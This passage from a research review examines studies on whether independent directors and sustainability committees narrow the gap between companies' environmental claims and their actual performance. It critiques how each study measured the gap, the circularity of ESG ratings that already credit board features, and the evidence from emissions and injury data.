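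Even a large effect would be hard to detect in this sample because the share of independent directors varies so little. Chinese rules require at least a third of a listed company's directors to be independent, and most companies stay near that minimum. The sample average was 32%, slightly below the requirement, so the data may use a different definition. The standard deviation was only 3 percentage points. With company effects included, the estimate depends on changes within each company, which are even smaller.

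Some of those movements probably come from arithmetic. A Chinese board of nine needs three independent directors, or 33%, but a board of ten needs four, or 40%. A company that adds one seat may therefore become noticeably more independent without intending to strengthen supervision. Ma and Ahmad did not hold board size constant, and size does seem to matter in China. In *Optimizing board structure for ESG integrity*, Yu and Hwang (2026) found that the gap was widest at boards of about 11 directors and narrower at smaller and larger ones. They used 13,037 yearly observations of Chinese companies, with company and year effects, but didn't test independence. The apparent effect of independence in the study of manufacturers could therefore be partly an effect of board size.

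### Comparing the results

The table below compares the four studies. The entry for Yu and colleagues in the last column relies on the assumption that their greenwashing score varies about as much as the similar score in the study of Chinese manufacturers.

| Study | Sample | How it measures the gap | Company effects | Change with ten points more independence, in standard deviations of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
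| Ghitti and colleagues | 500 largest US companies, 2012 to 2017 | Refinitiv rating minus Newsweek rating | No | +0.09 |
| Taglialatela and colleagues | 3,483 companies, 58 countries, 2002 to 2020 | Communication minus practice | No | +0.02 |
| Taglialatela and colleagues | The same | The same | Yes | +0.01 |
| Yu and colleagues | 1,925 companies, 47 countries, 2012 to 2016 | Amount of disclosure minus performance rating | No | About −0.07 |
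| Ma and Ahmad | 587 Chinese manufacturers, 2014 to 2023 | Amount of disclosure minus performance rating | Yes | −0.003 or −0.3, depending on units |

Apart from the larger reading of the Chinese result, every effect is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Knowing that a company had one more independent director than its rival would give an investor very little basis for deciding which company's report to believe. Averaging the four results wouldn't help much, because a company can have a wide gap on one measure and a narrow one on another.

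### Does the model explain the disagreement?

Two studies found wider gaps and two found narrower ones. In each pair, one study used company effects in its statistical model and the other didn't, so the disagreement would remain even if every study without company effects were wrong.

The choice of statistical model can still change a result a great deal. Taglialatela and colleagues' estimate shrank when they added company effects, and their correlation without controls had the opposite sign. Yu and Hwang found that larger boards had gaps 0.066 smaller before they matched companies on characteristics such as profitability and age, but 0.114 bigger afterwards. Their result concerns board size, but the effects of independence are about as small, and a different choice of controls could plausibly reverse them too.

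### Does the country explain it?

National differences are a more promising explanation for the contrast between the United States and China. Ghitti and colleagues cite research suggesting that independent directors do more for sustainability where social norms favour it, and less where the pressure comes from regulation. Boards in the two countries also differ greatly in independence. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of independent directors might take a Chinese company from three to four on a board of nine or ten, and an American company from nine to ten on a board of eleven.

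These changes could easily have opposite effects. The fourth outsider on a Chinese board may give the others enough support to challenge an executive, while the tenth on an American board may replace one of the last directors who know how the factories work. If so, the gap would narrow as a board first became more independent and widen again as it lost its remaining insiders. All four studies assume that each extra percentage point of independence has the same effect at 30% as at 85%. A simple test would be to let the effect vary with the level of independence, and the boards in the two international samples are varied enough for it.

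Differences between countries can't easily explain why the two international studies found effects with opposite signs. The studies cover many of the same countries, and the smaller study's period falls within the larger one's. The mix of companies differs, since Yu and colleagues included only large companies and Taglialatela and colleagues left out more industries. These differences might change the size of an effect, but they are a less obvious reason for its sign to reverse.

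### Does the measure explain it?

Differences in how the studies measured the gap best fit the pattern of results. The two studies that found narrower gaps were the only ones of the four that subtracted a performance rating from the amount of disclosure. Four studies are too few to prove that this is the reason, but the findings on Japan show how much the measure can matter. Yu and colleagues single out Japan as a country where companies disclose a lot relative to their performance, which suggests greenwashing, whereas Taglialatela and colleagues put Japanese companies among those that do the most relative to what they communicate.

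Much of this contradiction probably comes from how the researchers defined performance. Taglialatela and colleagues counted only environmental practices, while Yu and colleagues also counted corporate governance, on which Japanese companies averaged 11 out of 100, compared with 51 for the whole sample. A Japanese manufacturer with clean factories could therefore look like a greenwasher because of how its board was organised. The governance score may also count independent directors in a company's favour, which would make the gap appear smaller at companies with more of them.

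More generally, any gap is a difference between two scores, so the effect of independence on it is also a difference:

effect on the gap = effect on claims − effect on measured performance

In a hypothetical example, more independent boards raise the claims score by 0.10. If they raise one performance score by 0.15, the gap narrows by 0.05. If they raise another performance score by only 0.05, the gap widens by 0.05. For the same boards and companies, a researcher using the first performance score would conclude that independent directors prevent greenwashing, while a researcher using the second would conclude that they encourage it. When the effect on the gap is small, even a minor change in either score can reverse its sign.

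### What would be better evidence

All four studies count directors whom a database labels independent. Ghitti and colleagues note that such directors may be independent only in name and have reasons to side with insiders. If a chief executive fills an empty seat with an old friend who has no financial tie to the company, the share of independent directors may rise even as supervision weakens. Counting these directors together with ones who challenge executives would tend to hide any benefit from those who do. So the small effects in these studies don't rule out that some independent directors make a considerable difference.

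A rule that forces companies to change their boards would provide a better test than comparing companies that chose their own. In 2003, the main American stock exchanges adopted a requirement for a majority of independent directors. Researchers could compare how environmental claims and violations changed afterwards at companies that had to appoint new directors and at those that already complied. The two groups would still differ, perhaps because founding families controlled more of the companies that had to change, but those companies wouldn't have chosen when to change. Separate results for claims and violations would also show whether the new directors made companies more honest, reduced their violations or only led them to make fewer claims.

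## Studies of sustainability committees and the gap

Most early research on sustainability committees looked at companies' disclosure or their performance, rather than the gap between them. *Governing Corporate Social Responsibility Decoupling* (Gull, Hussain and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 such studies. Of the 11 on disclosure, six found that companies with a committee disclosed more or better, and five found no clear difference. Of the 12 on performance, ten found that companies with a committee did better. The two exceptions measured performance by enforcement actions and by environmental spending, while most of the others used ratings. *Do CSR Committees Pay Off?* (Lopes, 2026) still describes the evidence on committees and performance as mixed.

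If companies with committees both disclose more and perform better, the gap could go either way, depending on which rises more.

### The largest study

Gull and colleagues compared the gap at companies with and without a sustainability committee, using 25,629 yearly observations from 41 countries between 2003 and 2017. About 42% of the observations came from the United States. The researchers searched committee names for words such as "sustainability", "safety" and "ethics", and dropped observations that didn't match Bloomberg and Asset4 records of the committee. About 26% of the remaining observations had a committee.

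They measured the gap as Bloomberg's disclosure score minus the previous year's Asset4 performance score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Yu and colleagues used nearly the same measure in their study of independent directors, but first adjusted the two scores to a common scale.

Companies with a committee had a gap 0.006 lower than similar companies without one, with a standard error of about 0.002. That is 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.05 standard deviations. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to help an investor decide which of two companies to believe. The regression includes country, industry and year effects but no company effects, so the difference could also come from the kinds of companies that set up committees.

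### Does a lower number mean a narrower gap?

Gull and colleagues conclude that committees help companies bring their disclosure into line with their performance. But the average gap in their sample was already −0.324, meaning that disclosure scores were well below performance scores. A further fall of 0.006 moves the average further from zero, to −0.330.

They also ran separate regressions for negative and positive gaps. The coefficient on the committee was −0.018 for negative gaps and −0.016 for positive ones, and they concluded that a committee shrinks the gap in both cases. That is right for positive gaps, since a change from 0.100 to 0.084 brings the gap closer to zero. But a change from −0.300 to −0.318 takes it further from zero, unless they used absolute values in the regression.

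The regression for negative gaps seems to have kept their minus signs. For the sample's average company, the published equation gives a gap of roughly −0.3, leaving aside the adjustments for country, industry and year. If the minus signs had been removed, the result should have been positive. Most of the other coefficients also have the same signs as in the main regression, where the gap certainly keeps its sign. The committee coefficient of −0.018 therefore almost certainly means that negative gaps were wider at companies with a committee.

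The result for positive gaps matters most for greenwashing, but it is much less certain. Its standard error is about 0.008, so the plausible range just includes zero. Very few companies can have had a positive gap, because the average gap is 2.4 standard deviations below zero. If the gaps were normally distributed, about 190 of the 25,629 observations, or less than 1%, would be positive.

The gap is a disclosure score minus a performance score, and the two scores measure different things on different scales. Bloomberg's disclosure score rises with the amount of information a company publishes, while Asset4 rates a company's performance relative to other companies. The averages in Gull and colleagues' study imply a typical disclosure score of about 31 out of 100 and a typical performance score of about 63. A negative gap therefore doesn't show that a company is hiding its good work, although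 they interpret the average gap that way. The gap can be useful for comparing companies, but a gap of zero doesn't show that a company's disclosure matches its performance.

The study supports a more modest claim, that companies with committees disclose very slightly less relative to their performance ratings than other companies do. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that companies use committees to cover poor performance with long reports, but it doesn't show that the reports became more accurate.

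Future studies could avoid some of this confusion by measuring overstatement and understatement separately, since a single average could hide effects on both. *Aligning pay with purpose* (2025) takes this approach to executive pay and finds that tying it to environmental and social targets reduces overstatement but may encourage understatement.

### What happens to each score

Gull and colleagues also ran a regression on the sum of the disclosure and performance scores. Companies with a committee had a sum 0.082 higher. Because this regression uses the same companies and controls as the main one, the two results together reveal what happened to each score:

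disclosure + performance = +0.082

disclosure − performance = −0.006

Solving these gives a disclosure score 0.038 higher and a performance score 0.044 higher. This calculation uses a plain sum, as described in the article's appendix. The article's text describes the sum as divided by the logarithm of assets, which would make the calculation wrong, but the published range of 0 to 1.92 fits only a plain sum.

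For a company with the typical disclosure score of 31 and performance score of 63, having a committee would be associated with scores of about 35 and 67. Both differences are several times larger than the difference in the gap. Companies with committees therefore tend to have noticeably more disclosure and better ratings, but these differences nearly cancel out when a researcher subtracts one score from the other.

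This makes the result on the gap fragile. If Asset4 gave companies as little as 0.6 extra points for having a committee, that credit alone could produce the whole effect.

### Larger estimates that are hard to trust

Gull and colleagues tried several ways to deal with selection. In one, they matched each company that had a committee with a similar company that didn't, and the coefficient stayed at −0.006. Like control variables, though, matching accounts only for characteristics the researchers measured.

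Two other methods gave estimates of −0.083 and −0.091, which are about 14 and 15 times as large. The smaller estimate comes from a two-stage method. The researchers predicted whether a company would have a committee from how common committees were in its industry and country that year, then used the prediction in place of the company's actual choice. This works only if the prevalence of committees among a company's peers affects its gap solely by making it more likely to have a committee. That is doubtful, because a government that presses mining companies to create committees may also press them to publish more data.

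The −0.091 figure comes from the generalised method of moments. The researchers checked that method's assumptions with a Sargan test, which gave a p-value of 0.00. A value that low is evidence that the assumptions fail, though the researchers took it as reassuring. They reported a better value for the two-stage method, but the test needs at least two outside predictors and the article describes only one. The −0.006 is therefore the safer figure, though it leaves selection unresolved.

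The effect also varied by industry. In natural-resource industries the sign reversed, and companies with a committee had a gap 0.018 higher. Gull and colleagues suggest that these companies may create committees for show. The industry codes they used include forestry, metal mining and quarrying but not oil and gas extraction, so the finding does not cover oil companies. The estimate is based on 1,442 observations and has a plausible range of about 0.003 to 0.033. It also has the same problem with signs as the main result. If the average gap in these industries is negative too, an increase of 0.018 brings it closer to zero, which would mean that these industries' committees are the ones improving alignment.

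Among companies with above-average performance ratings, having a committee was associated with a gap 0.022 lower, while among the rest there was no association. Gull and colleagues again suspect that the second group had committees for show. But the performance rating is one of the gap's two components, and sorting companies by a component of the outcome can create or hide a relationship between committees and the gap. The split between well-governed and badly governed companies is open to a similar objection, because Asset4's governance score contributes to its overall rating.

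### Size, independence and length of service

Committees in the study had an average of 4.6 members, who had served on them for an average of 3.4 years. The researchers classed about 90% of members as independent, but they counted anyone who wasn't an executive, which is a looser standard than the stock exchanges' tests.

Each extra committee member was associated with a gap 0.003 lower, and each extra year of average service with a gap 0.002 lower. Two more members would therefore make as much difference as having a committee at all. The effect of independence is harder to interpret because the researchers report average independence as a fraction but its standard deviation in percentage points. When they put all the committee's characteristics into one equation, the coefficient on independence rounded to zero. Even if that coefficient is per percentage point, a ten-point increase in independence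 would lower the gap by less than 0.005.

A later study with the same lead author, *Sustainability committee and environmental decoupling* (Gull, Sarang and colleagues, 2024), reached partly opposite conclusions. It looked only at environmental disclosure and performance, using 11,801 yearly observations from 37 countries between 2002 and 2019.

| Feature | Overall gap, Gull and colleagues | Environmental gap, Gull, Sarang and colleagues |
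| --- | --- | --- |
| Having a committee | Lower | Lower |
| More members | Lower | Higher |
| Longer service | Lower | Higher |
| More independent members | Lower | Lower |
| More women | No clear difference | Lower |

Reasonable arguments support either result on committee size and length of service. More members can bring more knowledge, but each may leave the work to the others. A director who has served for eight years knows which plants cause trouble but may have become friendly with the people who run them.

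The narrower subject is a better explanation for the different results on committee size than the studies using opposite signs for the gap. Opposite signs would have reversed every row in the table, but the rows for having a committee and for independence agree. If a committee grows from four members to six by adding experts on labour and community relations, its oversight of social reporting may improve without anyone checking the emissions figures more closely. This could explain why larger committees don't narrow the environmental gap, but not why they would widen it.

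The result on committee size also depends heavily on the controls. In the 2022 study, the raw correlation between committee size and the gap was positive, at 0.06, and the coefficient became negative only after the researchers adjusted for company size, board size and other factors. Large companies tend to have both larger committees and higher gaps. A somewhat different set of controls or companies could easily have left the sign positive, as in the 2024 study. This explanation is weaker for length of service, where the raw correlation was already negative.

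These studies don't give reliable guidance on how large a committee should be or how long its members should stay. The case for independent members has a little more support. Caccialanza (2026), in *Steering Sustainability*, also argues that regulators and rating agencies should consider whether a committee is independent, not just whether it exists. The same study found fewer environmental and social controversies at companies whose chief financial officer (CFO) sat on the committee. Since a CFO is an executive, this suggests that a committee may do best with mostly independent members and one insider who knows how the company's figures are produced. But the finding could also arise because careful companies may be more likely to involve their CFO.

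### Environmental and social claims

A committee may affect some kinds of claims differently from others. Qiu (2023) tested this on 2,759 American companies between 2002 and 2021 in *Green or Blue?*, a doctoral thesis at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. "Blue" refers to bluewashing, or exaggerating a company's social conduct, a word that comes from the colour of the United Nations flag.

Qiu used yes-or-no items from Refinitiv to count 21 external actions, which are mostly disclosures and claims, and 20 internal ones, which are mostly policies and practices. The gap is:

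gap = (external actions − internal actions) / logarithm of total assets

The original internal items included having a sustainability committee. Qiu removed this item because a new committee would otherwise have narrowed the gap automatically. The regressions also include company effects, so the estimates come from at most the 416 companies that had a committee at some point.

Companies had a gap 0.067 higher when they had a committee (standard error 0.011), or 0.17 standard deviations. That is a larger effect than in the study of 41 countries, and in the opposite direction. Multiplying the coefficients by the average logarithm of assets, 8.17, turns them back into numbers of actions:

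| Subject | Change in external actions | Change in internal actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Social | +0.26 | −0.16 |
| Governance | +0.21 | +0.03 (not significant) |

If 100 companies of average size set up committees, these estimates imply about 10 more environmental claims and 19 more environmental practices in total. They also imply 26 more social claims and 16 fewer social practices. The environmental gap therefore fell while the social and governance gaps rose.

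Qiu argues that companies put effort into environmental work because it can save money, for example on energy, and settle for talk about social matters because outsiders can't easily check that talk. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that decoupling is easiest where outsiders can't judge the product. But Qiu's argument doesn't explain why internal social actions would fall, since a committee that only added talk would leave them unchanged. Perhaps something else changed at these companies at the same time, such as the chief executive.

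The overall increase is also less robust than the environmental decrease. When Qiu compared companies that adopted a committee with similar companies that never had one, the overall effect shrank to between 0.023 and 0.028, while the environmental effect roughly doubled, from −0.010 to about −0.020, and became clearly significant. Dividing by the number of items instead of the logarithm of assets also strengthened the environmental result.

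Ownership seems to matter too. Qiu's estimates imply that a committee goes with a smaller environmental gap only where institutions such as pension funds own more than about 64% of the shares:

effect on the environmental gap = 0.047 − 0.074 × share owned by institutions

The effect is +0.017 at 40% institutional ownership and −0.012 at 80%. Large investors may question the committee about its work, or they may prefer companies that were improving anyway.

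*Do Sustainability Committees Mitigate or Exacerbate ESG Decoupling?*, a more recent article in *Business Strategy and the Environment*, reports the same pattern. It uses the same number of companies and observations over the same years, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. Its conclusion that committees promote symbolic rather than substantive practices is too sweeping, given that environmental practices rose more than environmental claims.

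Qiu also offers a more innocent explanation, which is that companies may announce plans soon after forming a committee and carry them out later. A company might publish a policy on suppliers' working conditions in the committee's first year and need three more years to inspect the suppliers. In that case the gap should widen at first and then close. Qiu didn't test this, but it would be easy to test by measuring the gap in each year after a committee is formed.

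### European companies

European data give a more favourable picture. Erol and Çankaya (2023), in *The Impacts of Firm-Level and Country-Level Variables*, studied 326 companies in the STOXX 600, an index of large, medium and small European companies, from 2009 to 2020. Like Gull and colleagues, they subtracted a performance rating from Bloomberg's disclosure score, then adjusted for each industry's average.

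Companies with a sustainability committee had lower gaps on every measure. The difference was 3.7 points out of 100 for environmental matters, 3.3 for social matters, 2.0 for governance and 1.9 overall. Two other policies were associated with larger differences in the overall gap. It was 2.8 points lower at companies that linked executive pay to sustainability and 3.5 points lower at those with channels such as a whistleblower hotline. Companies with one of these policies often have several, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the committee.

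The sample also favours companies that report consistently, because Erol and Çankaya started with 580 companies and dropped those with more than two years of missing data. A committee may have an easier job at a company that has published figures every year for a decade than at one writing its first report.

| Study | Companies | Overall gap with a committee | Environmental gap with a committee |
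| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gull and colleagues | 41 countries | 0.6 points lower | Not tested |
| Gull, Sarang and colleagues | 37 countries | Not tested | Lower |
| Qiu | United States | About half an action higher | About a tenth of an action lower |
| Erol and Çankaya | Europe | 1.9 points lower | 3.7 points lower |

As in the research on independent directors, findings on the overall gap differ by how it is measured. Studies that subtract a performance rating from the amount of disclosure find lower gaps, while a study that compares claims with practices finds a higher one. The effect of measurement is hard to separate from differences between countries because Qiu studied only American companies, although American companies also make up 42% of the observations in the 41-country study.

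All three studies that examined environmental matters separately found a smaller gap at companies with a sustainability committee. Qiu's result is small but the most convincing of the three, because the study compares each company with itself over time and doesn't count the committee itself as a practice. The study still relies on companies' own accounts of their policies, so only measurements such as tonnes emitted can show whether the improvement was real.

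### Do committees make independent directors more effective?

Independent directors might do more good if they have a committee to work through. Ma and Ahmad tested this in their study of Chinese manufacturers by adding an interaction term, which lets the effect of independence differ between companies with and without a committee:

gap = a + b × independence + c × committee + d × (independence × committee) + other factors

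The effect of board independence is b without a committee and b + d with one. Ma and Ahmad found that independence was associated with a smaller gap, so b is negative. If b were −0.04, a committee would strengthen the effect to −0.06 if d were −0.02, or weaken it to −0.02 if d were +0.02.

Ma and Ahmad say that the committee "negatively moderates" the relationship between board characteristics and greenwashing. This could mean either that d is negative, and the committee helps independent directors, or that the committee weakens the relationship. The first meaning is more usual when b is also negative. But the article gives contradictory signs for one of its committee coefficients, so it is poor evidence for either conclusion.

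*Can effective board drive environmental innovation?*, a study of STOXX Europe 600 companies from 2011 to 2022, found that having a sustainability committee strengthened the positive link between board independence and environmental innovation. However, a company can develop cleaner products and still exaggerate how clean they are.

Other studies examined both committees and board independence but did not test whether one changes the effect of the other. In the 41-country study, board independence ten percentage points higher was associated with a gap about 0.01 lower, compared with 0.006 lower for having a committee. In standard deviations, the estimate for board independence is about −0.07, the same as in Yu and colleagues' data. Because both studies used the same two databases for overlapping years, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were separate.

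Erol and Çankaya found that ten points more board independence was associated with an overall gap 0.6 points lower but an environmental gap 0.4 points higher. In the same regression, having a sustainability committee was associated with a lower environmental gap. Erol and Çankaya suggest that independent directors who know little about environmental matters may make greenwashing worse. If they are right, a company would gain more from putting someone who understands emissions on its committee than from making its board more independent.

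## How ratings that already count the board can distort the results

Most of the studies above use a commercial rating to measure what a company does. If the rating includes points for the board itself, a study will find a link between boards and performance even when boards have no effect on what companies do.

Suppose a rating agency adds 3 points for a sustainability committee that has no influence on the company:

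rating = performance + 3 × committee

Among companies that perform equally well, those with a committee will have ratings 3 points higher. If the committee does have some influence, the regression adds the two together:

estimated effect = true effect + points awarded for the committee

A larger sample doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the sum more precise. In a study that subtracts the rating from a company's claims, the same 3 points make the gap between the two look narrower.

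### What the main rating counts

Most of these studies used ratings then called Refinitiv or Asset4, which the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) now publishes. *Environmental, social and governance scores from LSEG* (LSEG, 2022) describes a method that uses 186 measures, drawn mainly from companies' own reports. Of these, 56 belong to the governance pillar: 35 on management, 12 on shareholders and 9 on corporate social responsibility (CSR) strategy.

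The rating counts board independence in its management category, under a heading that also covers diversity and committees. This category makes up 67% of the governance pillar and between 15% and 34% of the whole rating, depending on the industry. Independence is only part of the category, so its weight is much smaller.

The document confirms that committees count, but it doesn't say whether sustainability committees do, because LSEG lists the 186 measures in a glossary available on request. The database does record whether a company has a sustainability committee, since Qiu used that item, as did Taglialatela and colleagues. The natural place to score it would be the CSR strategy category, which makes up 13% of the governance pillar and 3% to 7% of the whole rating. That category rewards a company's "practices to communicate" that it considers social and environmental matters in daily decisions,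 so a rating that researchers treat as performance partly measures communication.

Even a weight this small could matter. Gull and colleagues found a gap 0.6 points lower at companies with a committee. Having a committee could account for that whole difference if it raised the CSR strategy score by 20 points at a category weight of 3%, or by about 9 points at 7%. One extra "yes" among nine measures could plausibly raise the score that much, although they used an older version of the rating, which may have had different weights.

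The credit for a "yes" also depends on how many other companies earn it. On each governance measure, LSEG ranks a company against others from the same country. A company gets full credit for every company it beats and half for every one it ties with, which works out as:

score for a "yes" = 1 − (share of companies with a "yes") / 2

A "no" or a missing answer scores 0. If the rating treated sustainability committees this way, and the share of companies with one matched Chu and colleagues' counts, a company with a committee would score 0.965 in the United States, where 7% have one, and 0.66 in India, where 68% do. A researcher comparing the two countries might conclude that American committees accomplish more, when the American score is higher only because committees are rarer there.

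LSEG introduced a second model in March 2026, and *LSEG ESG Scores Methodology* (LSEG, 2026) explains it and lists all its indicators. The model scores companies from 0 to 5 on twelve themes. A company earns one point towards its board theme for publishing its percentage of independent directors and another if they are a majority. Without an independent chair, it can't score above 3 on that theme. Under the published weights, the board theme makes up about 10% of the total score for a company in heavy industry.

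In the new model, evidence that the board or one of its committees oversees climate risk counts towards the environmental pillar, and similar evidence about safety and human rights counts towards the social pillar, although no indicator simply records whether a company has a sustainability committee. In the climate theme, a company can't move up a level until it meets every requirement at its current one. Its carbon emissions relative to revenue can then change the score by at most one point. Researchers can therefore no longer exclude credit for board oversight by leaving out the governance pillar.

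LSEG also still sells the older ratings (*LSEG D&A ESG Scores Methodology*, LSEG, 2026), so two new studies that both use "LSEG scores" may count the board differently.

### Two identical companies

The direction of the error depends on whether points for having a sustainability committee count toward a company's communication score or its practice score. Two hypothetical paper companies each emit 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and paid one environmental fine this year. Before committees are counted, each scores 60 out of 100 for communication and 60 for practice. Only the second company has a sustainability committee, which adds 10 points to whichever score includes it.

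| | Without a committee | With a committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions, in tonnes | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Environmental fines | 1 | 1 |
| Gap if the committee counts as communication | 0 | +10 |
| Gap if the committee counts as practice | 0 | −10 |
| Gap if the committee counts as neither | 0 | 0 |
| Practice score above an industry median of 65, and a fine | No | Yes |

A researcher could use these companies to argue that committees encourage greenwashing, that they prevent it, or that they make no difference.

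Taglialatela and colleagues' international index counts a committee as communication. Having a committee or sustainability team adds one "yes" to their list, which automatically widens the measured gap by about 0.35. Their estimate with company effects was only 0.10 for the difference between a board with no independent directors and a fully independent one. If fully independent boards were 29 percentage points more likely to have a committee or team, that item alone would explain the entire estimate.

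The last row of the table applies to Ghitti and colleagues' measure of highly rated violators. If independent directors raise a company's rating, more companies with independent boards will be above the median, and any fine they receive will count as greenwashing. Companies that pollute just as much but have lower ratings won't be counted as greenwashers. This distortion arises only if the rating includes governance, because the older environmental pillar didn't count board independence.

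Ghitti and colleagues' comparison of ratings before and after deductions for scandals has a similar weakness. When a company's controversies score is lower than its rating, LSEG averages the two, so the deduction is half the difference between them. If two companies both had a controversies score of 40, a rating of 60 would fall by 10 points and a rating of 70 by 15. The same scandal therefore produces a wider gap between the before and after ratings at the company with the higher initial rating. Ghitti and colleagues found that this gap was 0.8 points wider with ten points more board independence. If every company had a deduction, 1.6 extra rating points for that additional independence would be enough to explain the wider gap. Nobody has shown that independence earned these companies that many points, but the rating's weights make it possible.

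### A recent study of ratings

Caccialanza and three co-authors try to explain the ratings themselves, rather than a gap calculated partly from ratings. They studied 16,505 yearly observations of 2,202 non-financial companies in 11 G20 countries from 2010 to 2021. They conclude that having a committee, and more independent directors on it, improves environmental and social performance.

Their design avoids the most direct form of circularity. They used the environmental and social ratings and left out the governance pillar, where the older model scores board independence and committees. They also identified committees using BoardEx, a separate database of company directors.

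An indirect form of this distortion remains, because these ratings reward policies and disclosure as well as results. In LSEG's example for water utilities, the emissions score adds up 22 measures. One is carbon emissions, and others cover whether the company has an emissions policy or a target. A company that has a policy but doesn't publish it gets the same zero as a company without one. A new committee could therefore raise the rating by having staff write down and publish what the company already does.

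Some of the findings also rest on few cases. Only about 710 observations (4.3%) have a committee. The chief financial officer sat on the committee in 0.1% of observations, or between 8 and 25, allowing for rounding. One or two more scandals could easily change the finding that companies with the chief financial officer on the committee had fewer controversies.

The result on committee independence is hard to interpret for another reason. The independent share of committee members averages 2.5% across the sample, which makes sense only if companies without a committee count as zero. Unless the regression also controls for having a committee, the estimated effect of independent members will include the effect of having a committee.

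Caccialanza and co-authors call for closer attention to committees. If rating agencies responded by awarding companies more points for having committees, the next study would find a stronger link between committees and ratings, even if the committees worked as before.

### Did the committee or the result come first?

Using a rating that left out the board would remove the circularity, but selection would remain, since companies that choose to have a committee may already differ from the rest. Reverse causation is also possible, where the outcome leads a company to create the committee. Committees will look harmful if chemical companies create them after spills, and beneficial if companies create them to publicise emissions cuts they have already made. Keresztúri and two co-authors cite research suggesting that companies may alter their disclosure to please rating agencies, and a new committee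 could be part of the same effort. The controversy indicators in the G20 study record disputes from the previous year, so some disputes may have happened before the committee existed.

Researchers have three common remedies, which deal with different parts of the problem.

Company fixed effects remove lasting differences between companies, but they don't remove the credit a rating gives for having a committee, because that credit starts when the company adopts one. If a company's conduct stays the same but its rating rises from 50 to 53 when it adopts a committee, the estimated effect in a regression with company fixed effects will be 3 points.

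A lagged model relates a company's result this year to whether it had a sustainability committee last year, so a spill this June can't be the reason the committee was formed. But a company may form a committee because it already plans to close its dirtiest plant, and emissions will then fall after the committee begins work. A lag also doesn't remove the credit that ratings give for having a committee, because the company keeps earning it every year.

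Researchers who match companies that have a sustainability committee with similar companies that don't can account for whether emissions were already falling, but not for plans that nobody recorded. Matching also doesn't remove the credit that ratings give for having a committee, because only one company in each pair has one.

Researchers can check whether the gap was already narrowing at the same rate two years before a company adopted its committee. If it was, the committee probably isn't the reason. Fixing circularity instead requires changing the outcome measure, as Qiu did by removing the committee from the list of internal practices before calculating the gap.

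### Why researchers still use ratings

Ratings cover far more companies and subjects than physical measurements do. LSEG rated more than 15,000 companies in 2022, with some records going back to 2002, and used 70 to 170 measures for each industry. No physical measurements offer comparable coverage of water management, suppliers' working conditions or biodiversity.

Policies are also worth studying for their own sake, because they are among the first things a board can change. Directors can approve an energy target this year, while a new furnace may take several years to build. LSEG argues that its climate score helps investors find companies that haven't yet cut emissions but are well placed to do so. A study that counted only lower emissions might miss the early work of a good committee.

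Because the agency publishes its weights, researchers can also calculate the most that the board items could add to a rating and check whether their estimated effect exceeds it. For example, CSR strategy is worth at most 7 points out of 100 in the older rating, so it couldn't produce a 10-point effect on its own.

This is a good defence of using ratings to learn which policies companies adopt and report. It is less convincing for claims about pollution, especially since several of the effects in this research are so small that the credit companies get for their boards could explain them.

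### Using incidents

Researchers can use incidents such as spills and explosions to measure a company's conduct without asking the company. Keresztúri and co-authors took their incidents from SAS Global OpRisk, a database of corporate losses. They flagged a company for greenwashing if its Refinitiv environmental score improved while it was responsible for severe environmental damage. They counted damage only where a court or regulator had established the company's responsibility.

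Among 1,218 large and medium-sized companies in 23 developed countries, the measure flagged about 7% at least once between 2008 and 2020, and more than 40% in the energy sector. Companies with more independent boards were significantly less likely to be greenwashers by this measure.

Ghitti and colleagues found the opposite with their violation measures, even though both studies combined a Refinitiv rating with evidence of harm. The difference may come from how each study used the rating. A company whose independent directors earn it 2 extra points every year will have a higher rating than otherwise similar rivals, but those points won't make its rating rise from one year to the next. A measure based on improvement is therefore less affected by these extra points than one based on a high rating. The studies also cover different countries and kinds of harm, so this is only a possible explanation.

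Half of the incident measure is still a rating, so if a company has a spill and adopts strict new policies in the same year, its score may rise and the measure may count a genuine reform as greenwashing. Keresztúri and co-authors point out that the scores rank companies against their peers, so the measure can't detect an entire industry exaggerating at once. It also leaves out routine emissions and any damage that a company conceals or avoids legal responsibility for. If independent directors made companies better at settling cases quietly, the directors would appear to prevent greenwashing.

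The sample also contains only about 85 cases (seven per cent of 1,218 companies), which leaves little information for separating independence from other features of a board.

Violation Tracker, another source of incident data, covers only American penalties. RepRisk, a commercial database, uses artificial intelligence to find incidents in published text. Keresztúri and co-authors consider it less transparent and note that its results differ significantly from human experts' assessments.

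A study that counted only spills, injuries or tonnes emitted, instead of using the rating, would remove the circularity completely. It could show whether companies with a committee do less damage, but it would need a separate measure of their claims to show whether they are more honest.

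## What happened to emissions, injuries and pollution when boards changed

Some researchers count tonnes of carbon dioxide, injured workers or broken safety rules instead of using ratings. Their most useful studies follow companies through a change in the board, such as a new sustainability committee or a rule that brings in outside directors. Several find real improvements, though the evidence is better for injuries than for emissions.

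### Companies that chose to have a committee

Chu and colleagues chose to use companies' reported emissions and injury rates rather than ratings. They related these figures to whether the company had a committee one, two or three years earlier. Their regressions include company and year effects and control for factors such as size, profit and the proportions of independent and female directors. The table shows the difference associated with having a committee, with standard errors in brackets.

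| Outcome | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon emissions | −1.0% (3.6) | −5.8% (3.6) | −8.8% (3.8) |
| Injuries and deaths per million hours worked | −5.6% (3.0) | −5.9% (3.2) | −8.1% (3.3) |

The difference in emissions is statistically significant only after three years, when it plausibly lies between about 1% and 16%. Chu and colleagues conclude that committees need three years to make a real difference, which would make sense if the work involves replacing boilers or furnaces. But the two-year estimate is only 3 percentage points smaller and about as uncertain, so the data can't reliably show when the change happened. The injury results look steadier, but the ranges for the first two years just include zero, and the results are significant only by a looser standard.

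The timing is also harder to interpret than the column headings suggest. The regression variable is whether a company had a committee in a given year, not whether it had just created one. The three-year estimate therefore compares emissions from the committee's third year onwards with emissions in all earlier years, including the committee's first two. The one-year estimate covers mostly the same years but is close to zero, which is odd if committees cause a lasting 9% cut. A graph of average emissions in each year before and after companies created their committees would show when emissions fell and whether they were already falling beforehand.

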